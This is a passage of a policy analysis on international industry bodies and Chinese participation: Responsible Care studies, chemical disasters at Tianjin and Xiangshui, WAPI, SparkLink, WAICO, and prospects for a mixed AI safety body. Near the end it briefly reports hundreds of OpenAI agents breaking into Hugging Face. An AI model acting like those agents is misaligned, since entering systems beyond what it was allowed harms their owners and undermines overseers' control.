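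The same two economists got a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they instead matched each member plant with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66.

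The smaller figure is easier to believe. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that member plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. If the larger estimate were right, member plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That is a very large gap, even if member plants are bigger and more hazardous. The larger estimate was also only weakly significant, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The smaller, matched figure implies that membership cut accidents by about 30 per cent, which would still be a considerable reduction.

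Membership might prevent accidents without reducing pollution because companies have a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents. A company that avoids an explosion saves on damage, insurance and lawsuits, and it can prevent many accidents by getting managers to pay attention. Responsible Care probably helped with this by requiring chief executives to sign a yearly report and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals concerned. If this is right, the programme worked where companies already had their own reason to improve and needed reminding of it.

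Researchers have not detected any benefit from outside certification, which should have helped with the free riders. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant change in members' accidents after certification became compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, got the same result for emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. Emissions are easier to measure, so the emissions study is stronger evidence that certification didn't help.

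Andrew King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes need both impartial checks and pressure from regulators or campaigners. An auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution plan, but if the company chose an easy target, a certificate will not make it cleaner. American nuclear operators faced more pressure because insurers and a regulator backed their reviews.

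### How China joined

Foreign companies brought the programme to China. The Association of International Chemical Manufacturers (AICM), founded in 1988, includes most of the large foreign chemical companies there. It launched a "Responsible Care Beijing Manifesto" in 2008, which members signed again in Shanghai in June 2014, according to Air Liquide (2014). In April 2024 nearly 30 of its members signed the Global Charter in Shanghai, China Daily reported.

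Chinese companies joined Responsible Care through the China Petroleum and Chemical Industry Federation (CPCIF), founded in 2001, when the government abolished the bureau that had run the industry. The federation held a forum on Responsible Care with ICCA in March 2014. By then China made a third of the world's chemicals, according to CHEManager's *Chinese, Global Chemicals Industries Join Forces to Advance Sustainable Development in China* (2014). On 18 September 2015 more than 300 chief executives from the federation's member companies signed the Global Charter in Shanghai. ICCA's *All Aboard* put the federation's share of the Chinese oil and chemical industry at 70 per cent. ICCA's *Membership* also lists the federation as a member, alongside the European industry's council.

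ICCA expects companies in the programme to report environmental, health and safety indicators each year. In 2015 it said that such figures from China would enable the government to act, but it did not say whether the public would see them or what would happen to a company that did not report.

The list of signatories is not much of a check either. ICCA's *Responsible Care Global Charter* (2022) names more than 580 companies as of March 2021. Well over a hundred are Chinese, including the three state oil companies and ChemChina, the state chemical group. Several are industrial parks, whose managers do not run the plants inside them. The list records who once signed, and nobody seems to have checked whether they are still committed. It still gives Ellen Kullman as head of DuPont, which she left in 2015, and includes Chemtura, an American company that Lanxess bought in 2017. One Chinese group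 appears twice, as Huafeng and as Huafon, with the same chief executive.

### Tianjin and Xiangshui

On 12 August 2015, nitrocellulose that had dried out in the heat ignited in a warehouse at the port of Tianjin where Ruihai International Logistics stored dangerous goods. The fire reached several hundred tonnes of ammonium nitrate, and the explosions left 173 people dead or missing, most of them firefighters and police officers. The rules required 1,000 metres between such a warehouse and its neighbours, but homes stood much closer. Ruihai had obtained its permits through bribery and personal connections.

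On 21 March 2019 an explosion at Jiangsu Tianjiayi Chemical, in an industrial park in Xiangshui county, killed 78 people. The company had illegally stored nitration waste for years and hidden it from regulators, and the waste heated up and exploded. Safety inspectors had found 13 problems at the plant a year earlier.

Neither Ruihai nor Tianjiayi appears to have been a signatory. Ruihai ran a warehouse rather than a chemical plant, and its site had exploded five weeks before the Chinese companies signed in Shanghai, so it could not have been among them. ICCA did not mention the disaster when it announced the ceremony. ICCA's 2021 list of signatories has 14 entries that begin with "Jiangsu", but Tianjiayi is not one of them. ICCA may have removed Tianjiayi after it caused 78 deaths, although it seems to have rarely removed other companies.

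Signatories can still have such disasters. In November 2018 vinyl chloride gas leaked from a ChemChina subsidiary's plant in Zhangjiakou and caught fire on the road outside, killing 24 people. ICCA's list names Ren Jianxin as ChemChina's signatory. He had retired as chairman that summer, so the group had almost certainly signed before the fire. One accident at a very large group is little evidence either way about the programme's average effect, but it shows that a chief executive's signature may not affect how a plant several layers below is run.

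The state responded to these accidents with prosecutions, closures and new laws. After Tianjin, courts convicted 49 people, including 25 officials and 11 employees of private firms that provided safety assessments and similar services. In 2016 the government ordered a three-year campaign on hazardous chemicals, and in 2017 it told chemical producers in crowded urban areas to move, improve or close by 2025. After Xiangshui, the local government shut the industrial park permanently, and Jiangsu province closed hundreds of chemical plants. A 2021 change to the criminal law let prosecutors charge managers who ignored certain serious dangers before anyone had died. The Work Safety Law, revised the same year, made liability insurance compulsory in high-risk industries, and a separate law on hazardous chemicals took effect in May 2026.

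In both cases, private assessors had approved dangerous sites, and investigators found false reports. This suggests that outside certification may not fix a voluntary programme in China. The assessors worked for the companies they assessed and were more afraid of losing a client than of an explosion. Criminal penalties may have changed that, and insurers have a better reason to look closely because they would have to pay for an explosion, but neither depends on whether a company has joined Responsible Care.

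### What a fair test in China would need

The studies that measured the effect of membership all used American plants, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of Chinese plants. China's national accident figures can't show whether the charter made plants safer, because officials were also closing plants and prosecuting managers during the years when accidents fell. The Ministry of Emergency Management counted 176 chemical accidents in 2018 and 122 in 2021. Deaths rose from 223 in 2018 to 274 in 2019, the year of the Xiangshui explosion, and were down to 150 in 2021.

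A researcher would first need to know when each company joined, which plants it owned at the time and which companies later left. The federation must have most of this. The researcher would also need a record of accidents at each plant, including those that killed no one, but Chinese companies have often concealed even fatal ones. Members may also report accidents more honestly than other companies, in which case joining would seem to make them more dangerous.

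The closures would also distort the comparison. If Jiangsu mostly closed small, badly run plants outside the programme, the remaining non-members would be better on average, and members would look worse beside them without having changed. The researcher would have to keep the closed plants in the study up to the day they shut. The timing is an equally serious problem, because 300 companies signed on one day, shortly after Tianjin, when every chemical company in China was expecting inspectors. Companies that joined later, at different times, would be more useful to study.

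Even with good records, serious accidents may be too rare to show whether membership makes plants safer. Suppose a researcher compared 300 member plants with 300 similar non-members, and the non-members had 1.6 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, about the rate Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recorded at American member plants. Over ten years the non-members would have 48 accidents. If membership cut accidents by 30 per cent, the members would have about 34. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so the researcher could not be confident that the programme had any effect.

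Pollution would be easier to study. Since 2014 China has required some 15,000 large polluters to publish readings from automatic monitors, often every hour. The readings cover common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide rather than the toxic chemicals in the American reports, and factories have sometimes tampered with the monitors. But the readings would allow a comparison much like King and Lenox's if the federation released its membership dates.

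## Chinese-founded bodies: what follows exclusion?

Chinese chemical companies joined Responsible Care by signing a charter that foreign associations had drafted, but in other fields Chinese companies and officials have founded their own organisations. The 26 consortia's lawyers had cited WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard, as a sign of what exclusion leads to, but it is a poor example because nobody had shut Chinese companies out of work on Wi-Fi when Beijing promoted the standard.

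### WAPI and the Wi-Fi mandate

WAPI encrypts the traffic between a device and a wireless network and lets each check the other's identity. China had a good technical reason to want something like it, because Wi-Fi's original encryption was easy to break and the IEEE did not finish a proper replacement, 802.11i, until 2004. In May 2003, according to a timeline by ANSI, the Chinese government issued two standards that required WAPI and were to become compulsory on 1 December.

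Foreign companies objected mainly to the conditions. Beijing gave the secret encryption method only to selected Chinese companies. Slides from Stanford University (2006) put their number at 11, while InternetNews' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* reported about half a dozen. A foreign maker had to work with one of them and, according to InternetNews, share confidential material in co-production deals. Foreign companies therefore risked exclusion from the world's fastest-growing wireless market in 2003.

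The Chinese government first postponed the deadline to June 2004. In March 2004 the US Secretary of State, the Commerce Secretary and the Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers, a step ANSI called unprecedented. On 21 April China agreed to postpone the mandate indefinitely. IEEE Spectrum reported that it also agreed to work with international standards bodies on revising WAPI.

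China then took WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards bodies vote. After more than a year of argument, members approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI in parallel ballots that ended on 8 March 2006. Redmond Channel Partner (2006) relayed a Chinese report that officials would promote WAPI at home anyway. *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006) reports that China asked ISO to annul the result, accusing the IEEE of conspiracy, insults and intimidation, though the state news agency gave no details. In June the Chinese delegation walked out of the meeting ISO had called to hear its appeal (Route Fifty, *More WiFi*, 2006).

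China mandated WAPI almost three years before the defeat, so the defeat did not create it, though it may have made Beijing more determined. But InformationWeek reported that China's information ministry was backing a new domestic WAPI group as the ISO voting closed, while the IEEE was still offering to harmonise the two standards. Chinese regulators later allowed phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added WAPI to iPhones for China in 2010. WAPI therefore survived alongside Wi-Fi where Beijing could require it, and Chinese manufacturers kept making Wi-Fi products for other markets.

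### Home-grown technology inside 3GPP

In the same years Beijing also wanted its own mobile phone technology, but it worked through the existing bodies to get one. Datang, a state-owned company, developed a 3G system, TD-SCDMA, with Germany's Siemens. The ITU accepted it in 2000 as one of several 3G standards, and 3GPP added it to its specifications the following year. In 2009 the government licensed China Mobile to use TD-SCDMA, and licensed China Unicom and China Telecom to use foreign systems.

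TD-SCDMA had almost no customers abroad. But Chinese companies then worked with Ericsson, Nokia and others in 3GPP on TD-LTE, a version of 4G that operators in India, Japan and the United States also adopted. Chinese companies also stayed in 3GPP after Huawei's listing.

WAPI ended in a walkout and TD-SCDMA in long cooperation. Industrial policy cannot explain the difference, because it was behind both. Secrecy is a likelier reason. Foreign engineers could read and build TD-SCDMA, whereas WAPI relied on a cipher that Beijing published only shortly before the ISO vote. A large European company also backed TD-SCDMA.

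### SparkLink after Huawei's listing

The SparkLink Alliance looks more like what the consortia's lawyers feared. Huawei led its founding on 22 September 2020, 16 months after BIS put the company on the Entity List. The alliance develops NearLink, a short-range wireless technology meant to do the work of both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. ABI Research's *As the Short-Range Wireless Evolution Continues* describes NearLink's low-energy mode as an alternative to Bluetooth that can also measure distances to within a metre, which a phone must do to work as a car key.

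According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, members finalised the first version in November 2021 and released it a year later, and Huawei put NearLink into its Mate 60 phones in August 2023. The newspaper also reported that NearLink can connect ten times as many devices as Wi-Fi 6 and uses less than half the power of Bluetooth, though these figures probably come from the technology's promoters. The alliance released 21 standards for the second version on 30 March 2024, according to SESEC, a project that reports on Chinese standards for European standards bodies.

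The alliance has grown quickly. *Huawei takes the lead in establishing the SparkLink Alliance*, on the fan site Huawei Update, counted more than 140 members at an early stage. DIGITIMES counted over 300 in 2023, and SESEC nearly 1,000 in March 2024. DIGITIMES described the members as primarily Chinese but did not give a foreign share. All the members that SESEC and Huawei Update name are Chinese, including Xiaomi, Lenovo, China Mobile, several carmakers, and research institutes that work for ministries. If Western companies have joined, they are not prominent.

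In *China's homegrown NearLink wireless tech to challenge Wi-Fi dominance, says DIGITIMES Research*, Wu attributes NearLink to the 2019 suspensions, which she says showed Chinese companies that they needed their own standards. She dates NearLink's formation to 2019, a year before the alliance existed, so she may mean the start of the technical work. Her explanation is plausible for Huawei. But in 2020 Washington stopped chipmakers around the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, which threatened the company far more than limits on its role in the Wi-Fi Alliance did.

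The suspensions do less to explain why the other members joined. Xiaomi and Lenovo were not on the Entity List and had kept their places in the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth bodies. They may have feared being next, or wanted to please Huawei or the government. Huawei also had an ordinary commercial motive in patents, and NearLink uses the polar codes that Huawei had promoted in 3GPP.

The timing of the growth also counts against exclusion as the main cause. SparkLink's membership roughly tripled between 2023 and March 2024, after the September 2022 rule let American bodies ease their limits on Huawei. By then, companies would have had less reason to join just because American bodies restricted Huawei, but they may not have trusted the US government to keep the rules loose.

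SparkLink's members have not left the older bodies. Lenovo holds the highest class of membership in the Bluetooth group. At a NearLink forum held during an IEEE standards conference, Huawei's chief scientist for wireless communications proposed that the company's devices support NearLink as well as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, according to the Newsfile press release *Wireless Short-Range Communication Technology and Standardization Forum Held During IEEE SA Conference*. He had little choice, because a phone with only NearLink could not connect to most of the world's headphones and routers.

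### The World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference began in 2014 as an annual meeting in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the provincial government. On the last night of that first meeting, the organisers pushed a draft declaration under delegates' hotel doors. It endorsed "internet sovereignty", the idea that each state should govern the internet on its own territory. Some foreign guests objected, and the organisers dropped the declaration.

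The World Internet Conference became an international organisation based in Beijing on 12 July 2022, according to its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). GSMA was one of the founders, along with Alibaba, Tencent, a Chinese laboratory and two state bodies, including CNCERT/CC, which receives reports of software flaws from MIIT. Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the Cyberspace Administration, became the conference's chairman.

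The organisation says it started with about 100 member institutions, companies and individuals from nearly 20 countries. If each foreign country had only one member, foreigners would have made up a little under a fifth of the total. The real share may have been much higher, but it can't be calculated from the number of countries.

The organisation mainly holds meetings and publishes reports. It also runs a programme on AI safety and governance, whose leaders include scientists from Shanghai AI Lab and Peking University and a member of a UN advisory body on AI. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, is an observer. Contributors to one of the World Internet Conference's reports on AI safety came from Alibaba Cloud, China Telecom and CAICT, and from the University of Cambridge and the Cloud Security Alliance, an American industry body.

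Exclusion did not cause this organisation. The Wuzhen meetings began five years before Huawei's listing, and the officials behind them had a view of how states should govern the internet. Chinese members did not have to choose between bodies either. The state-owned operators kept their seats on GSMA's board, and Alibaba still belongs to the W3C. GSMA had its own reason to take part, because it runs a trade show in Shanghai.

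### A new organisation for AI

In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the proposal did not win formal approval that year.

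On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Ten of the signatories are African and twelve are Asian, including China. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists the others as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July.

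China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He said the organisation was still being set up. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the decree by which Russia accepted the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

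WAICO admits states, not companies, so Western companies have not refused to join and Chinese ones have not had to leave another body. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that, under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. It may also set up working groups, which could give companies a way to contribute.

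Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of principles agreed at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. China does not belong to the partnership. SESEC calls WAICO the partnership's counterpart, oriented towards developing countries. There is less overlap with Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under the initiative on 15 November. None of the ten was among the 37 countries known to have signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July.

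Exclusion is part of the argument for WAICO. A Chinese institute summarised in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts it with an American approach centred on export controls. But those controls keep advanced chips from China, while WAICO's stated purpose is to govern AI and spread its use. China was not wholly shut out of AI governance, since Britain invited it to the first AI safety summit in November 2023, where it signed the declaration. Xi Jinping had launched his Global AI Governance Initiative a month earlier, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing would probably have wanted such an organisation without the chip controls, though the controls have surely made it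 easier to recruit countries that fear the same treatment.

In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Beijing gave up little by making the offer, because it came just before the APEC summit and Washington was very unlikely to accept.

### Voice for poorer countries or for Beijing?

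The Chinese case for such organisations is that existing ones leave out most of the world. None of 3GPP's seven partners comes from Africa or Latin America, and small countries seldom have engineers to send to its working groups. WAICO gives ten African governments a place before anyone has written its rules. CGTN (2026) presented it as an answer to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat called for affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A body of rich countries has less reason to put these practical needs first.

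Critics argue that the Chinese state directs all these bodies. Caixin Global (2026), itself a Chinese outlet, linked WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and noted that it is outside the UN system. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and keeps the treaty documents. Chinese companies also stand to gain if poorer countries train their engineers on Chinese models. The critics' argument is strongest for the World Internet Conference, whose chairman was the country's chief internet regulator. State direction is harder to judge at SparkLink, because Huawei's commercial interests would explain much of what SparkLink does.

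The two cases are compatible, because a state can serve its own interests by giving poorer countries something they want. Whether those countries also gain influence depends on how the Council makes decisions. If Beijing drops a proposal because African members oppose it, or the Council adopts something Beijing resisted, the claim that the Council gives them a voice will be much stronger. It would also help to know who funds the Secretariat and appoints its head, and whether members can get computing power without buying it from Chinese companies. For SparkLink, the comparable evidence would be a foreign company on its board, or a standard that its members adopted over Huawei's objections.

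Two kinds of evidence would show whether exclusion produces rival bodies. Patent filings could show whether Huawei had developed the main parts of NearLink before it was put on the Entity List in May 2019. If it had, the listing at most sped up the work. Researchers could also compare Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that are not on it. If the listed companies joined Chinese standards bodies sooner and sent fewer engineers to the older bodies, exclusion would be the more likely cause. If both groups joined at the same rate, government policy or the appeal of the Chinese market would explain more.

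## Which conditions carry over to AI safety bodies

American and Chinese AI developers have no body in which they exchange safety information the way nuclear operators do in WANO. WAICO, the organisation China founded in 2026, admits only governments, and the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese member. In 2018 the Chinese search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, an American group that discusses responsible uses of AI. Baidu left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost.

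### Six conditions and their exceptions

The older industries suggest six conditions that help Chinese and Western companies stay in the same body, though at least one case fits each condition poorly.

| Condition | Case that supports it | Case that strains it | AI developers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members publish their work | 3GPP posts its meeting papers and did not have to shut Huawei out | WANO keeps its reports secret and has kept its Chinese members | They publish many safety policies and test methods, but few warnings |
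| Export law exempts the work | The Wi-Fi Alliance welcomed full collaboration again once BIS loosened its rules | GSMA's board has kept Chinese and American operators together without an exemption | The exemption covers published standards but few confidential warnings |
| An association or plant operator holds the seat, not the disputed company | The World Semiconductor Council met under the chairman of a blacklisted company | Hundreds of Chinese companies signed up to Responsible Care through a federation, and nobody seems to check them | China has an AI industry alliance, but no joint body includes it |
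| One member's failure hurts the others | Nuclear operators inspect each other because an accident anywhere can close plants everywhere | Careless chemical companies could shelter behind the industry's shared reputation | Partly true |
| Leaving costs a member business | Airlines need IATA's audit to sell seats with many foreign partners | Huawei passed GSMA's tests and still lost 5G markets | A developer can sell models without joining anything |
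| No government can demand to hear first | Microsoft cut early warnings to companies that must report flaws to their governments | FIRST kept Alibaba as a member despite China's reporting rules | Chinese members cannot promise this |

A body can manage without some of these conditions if it has others. WANO's members don't publish their reviews, but they fear each other's accidents. Members of 3GPP have less to fear from a badly run competitor, but they work in public and need their equipment to be compatible. AI developers meet each condition only to a small degree, so whether a body could work for them depends heavily on what they want to exchange.

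### What the Frontier Model Forum does

When the four founding companies announced the Forum in July 2023, they said it would admit organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe and are willing to contribute to joint work. They did not mention nationality, but they defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, this would exclude any company that trails the leaders, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. On a looser reading, a developer like Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi K3 model, could meet the technical test. Its commitment to safety would be a matter of judgement, presumably for the existing members.

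In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats such as attempts to break into those systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Most of these exchanges are confidential, and the 2024 export exemption seldom covers exchanges of that kind.

The best-known use of the Forum has more to do with business than with accidents. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carries the story Bloomberg broke in April 2026, describes how members use the Forum to detect Chinese developers that distill their models without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it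 took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

AI companies need each other's help to catch someone copying their models, because the copier can spread its requests across several companies. Suppose a copier wants nine million answers and opens 3,000 accounts at each of three American companies. Each account asks only 1,000 questions, which looks like ordinary use. If the companies compare records and find the same payment details behind accounts at all three, they can close those accounts together.

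Even American companies share only a limited amount of this information. According to the Hindustan Times, members are unsure how much competition law lets them tell each other and would like clearer guidance from the government. Admitting a Chinese developer would make sharing harder still, because the others could hardly discuss how to catch Chinese copiers in front of a company they suspect of copying. They could move that work to a separate group, but a Chinese member that knew the others were meeting without it to discuss Chinese copying would have less reason to share anything else with them.

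### The accusation against six Chinese developers

The US government took up the companies' complaint on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They also claimed that distillation was the core of the six companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

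Knowing about copying is a much weaker charge than directing it. The agencies also say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released that model in August 2025. DeepSeek may still have copied American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations. But as of April, the American developers had not provided evidence of how much Chinese progress depended on copying, according to the Hindustan Times.

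Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected the accusation the next day, urging Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to self-reliance, according to WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, an Associated Press report. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to the agency's questions. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* adds that Mao had not read the specific reports.

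The agencies recommended that American companies share intelligence about copying with each other, cloud platforms and other intermediaries that sell access to models. They also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which could undermine joint safety testing. A Chinese team testing an American model would send it thousands of systematic questions, much as a copier does. If the company secretly altered its answers, the team's results would not describe the model that ordinary customers use. Testers could register in advance, but the developer would then know when they were testing its model. Anthropic has gone further, barring Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude since 2025.

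Some of the accused companies also face actual or possible export restrictions. BIS put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A body that admitted DeepSeek now might have to restrict it with a few days' notice.

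US export controls can treat companies in the same group differently, as Alibaba's case shows. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to list Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reported. BIS cited a significant risk that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced chips, but its rule described no specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba called the listing erroneous. The listing does not cover the parent company, and the suspended affiliates rule would not change this, because it extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own. An American could therefore discuss an unpublished test with an Alibaba engineer from Hangzhou but might need a licence to discuss it with one from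 Apex.

### Promises in Seoul and Beijing

Rivals find it easier to make the same public promises. MLex (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul Commitments, as did the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. Signatories promise to publish a framework for assessing risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below their own limits.

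Anthropic and MiniMax both signed the list, and a year after MiniMax did, Anthropic accused it of copying Claude. Both could stay on the list because signing does not require a company to tell the others anything in confidence. For the same reason, the list would not help a company that needed to warn the others.

No account so far lists DeepSeek as a signatory of the Seoul Commitments, but it was among the 17 companies that signed the Chinese version in December 2024. Singer points out that voluntary texts from the AI Industry Alliance, the MIIT-guided body that organised the Chinese version, have led to law before. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups, under officials from CAICT, MIIT's research institute, issued recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore take a promise made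 through the alliance more seriously than its voluntary status suggests, because it might later become compulsory.

The alliance would be the obvious Chinese member of a body modelled on the World Semiconductor Council. If the Frontier Model Forum were its American counterpart, American developers would not have to decide whether to admit DeepSeek or Zhipu. But the ministry that guides the alliance also collects reports of software flaws. A council of associations would therefore avoid most of the blacklist problem but make the confidentiality problem worse. It would suit discussions of definitions and general policy, but few companies would trust it to handle warnings.

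### The channel between the two governments

Meanwhile, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create an official AI dialogue, which they had discussed in May, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the White House's account. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese account was similar, except that the White House preferred Trump's term "super intelligence".

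On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump announced the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said they had also agreed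 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but no written statement after the talks included that agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The announcements left it unclear whether anyone could yet use the incident channel.

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Even a well-defined line can fail, as it did in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the proposed line would require the two governments to recognize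 that they share vulnerabilities, but would not require strategic trust between them.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, noted that the plan had no role for companies. This matters because a developer will often be the first to know what its systems did. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If similar agents entered a Chinese power company's network, US officials would have to persuade Beijing quickly that they had not ordered an attack, and the evidence would be in OpenAI's logs.

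### Five tasks for a mixed body

Developers could work together most easily on common terms and test methods. If they intend to publish what they write, the 2024 exemption lets Americans draft it with any Chinese company, including Zhipu, as long as the technology involved is lightly controlled. They could agree how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task and whether testers first switch off its safeguards. These choices can change the test result. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts will probably fail if tested once, but has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

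The test questions should usually stay private. Published questions about making a pathogen might help someone make one, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them. Members could publish the testing method and let each developer, or an independent laboratory, keep its own questions. They could also agree on a definition of "incident" and offer it to the two governments.

Reports of past incidents are harder to share, but much of the work could still be public. Once a developer has closed the security gap its agents used, it can publish what happened, which takes that information outside US export rules. Airlines can pool reports with the names removed because many airlines contribute. Far fewer companies build the most advanced models, so a report of hundreds of agents breaking into a model-sharing site would identify the developer even after careful editing. Developers would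 need some assurance that a frank report would not be used against them in court, and Chinese developers might also need official permission, given how little Beijing has released about the China Eastern crash.

Warnings about dangerous capabilities fail most of the conditions. Suppose an American developer discovers that a cheap change in training makes its model much better at attacking power stations. Other developers need to check their own models, but a full explanation would tell them how to get the capability. The developer could not publish that explanation, and might need a licence to give it to a listed company. A Chinese recipient could not be sure of keeping it from the security services. The developer could instead say only that others should test for this skill before their next release, which would reveal no technology and might be enough. But knowing that something is possible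 also helps a rival decide where to spend its money, so companies would probably send such a warning only when they thought the danger was close. A message from one government to another might be more realistic, provided the governments decide what to do with it.

How well members could share information about security threats depends on who is attacking. If criminals are stealing access to everyone's models, members can exchange the internet addresses and malicious files involved without revealing much about their own systems, but they cannot do this if the suspected thief is another member. Warnings about unrepaired flaws fall between these two cases. For these warnings, a limit like Microsoft's on any member legally required to report unexploited flaws would work better than a ban on Chinese members. Chinese members would get the least valuable part of the service, but they would know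 why, and members from any other country with a similar law would be treated the same way.

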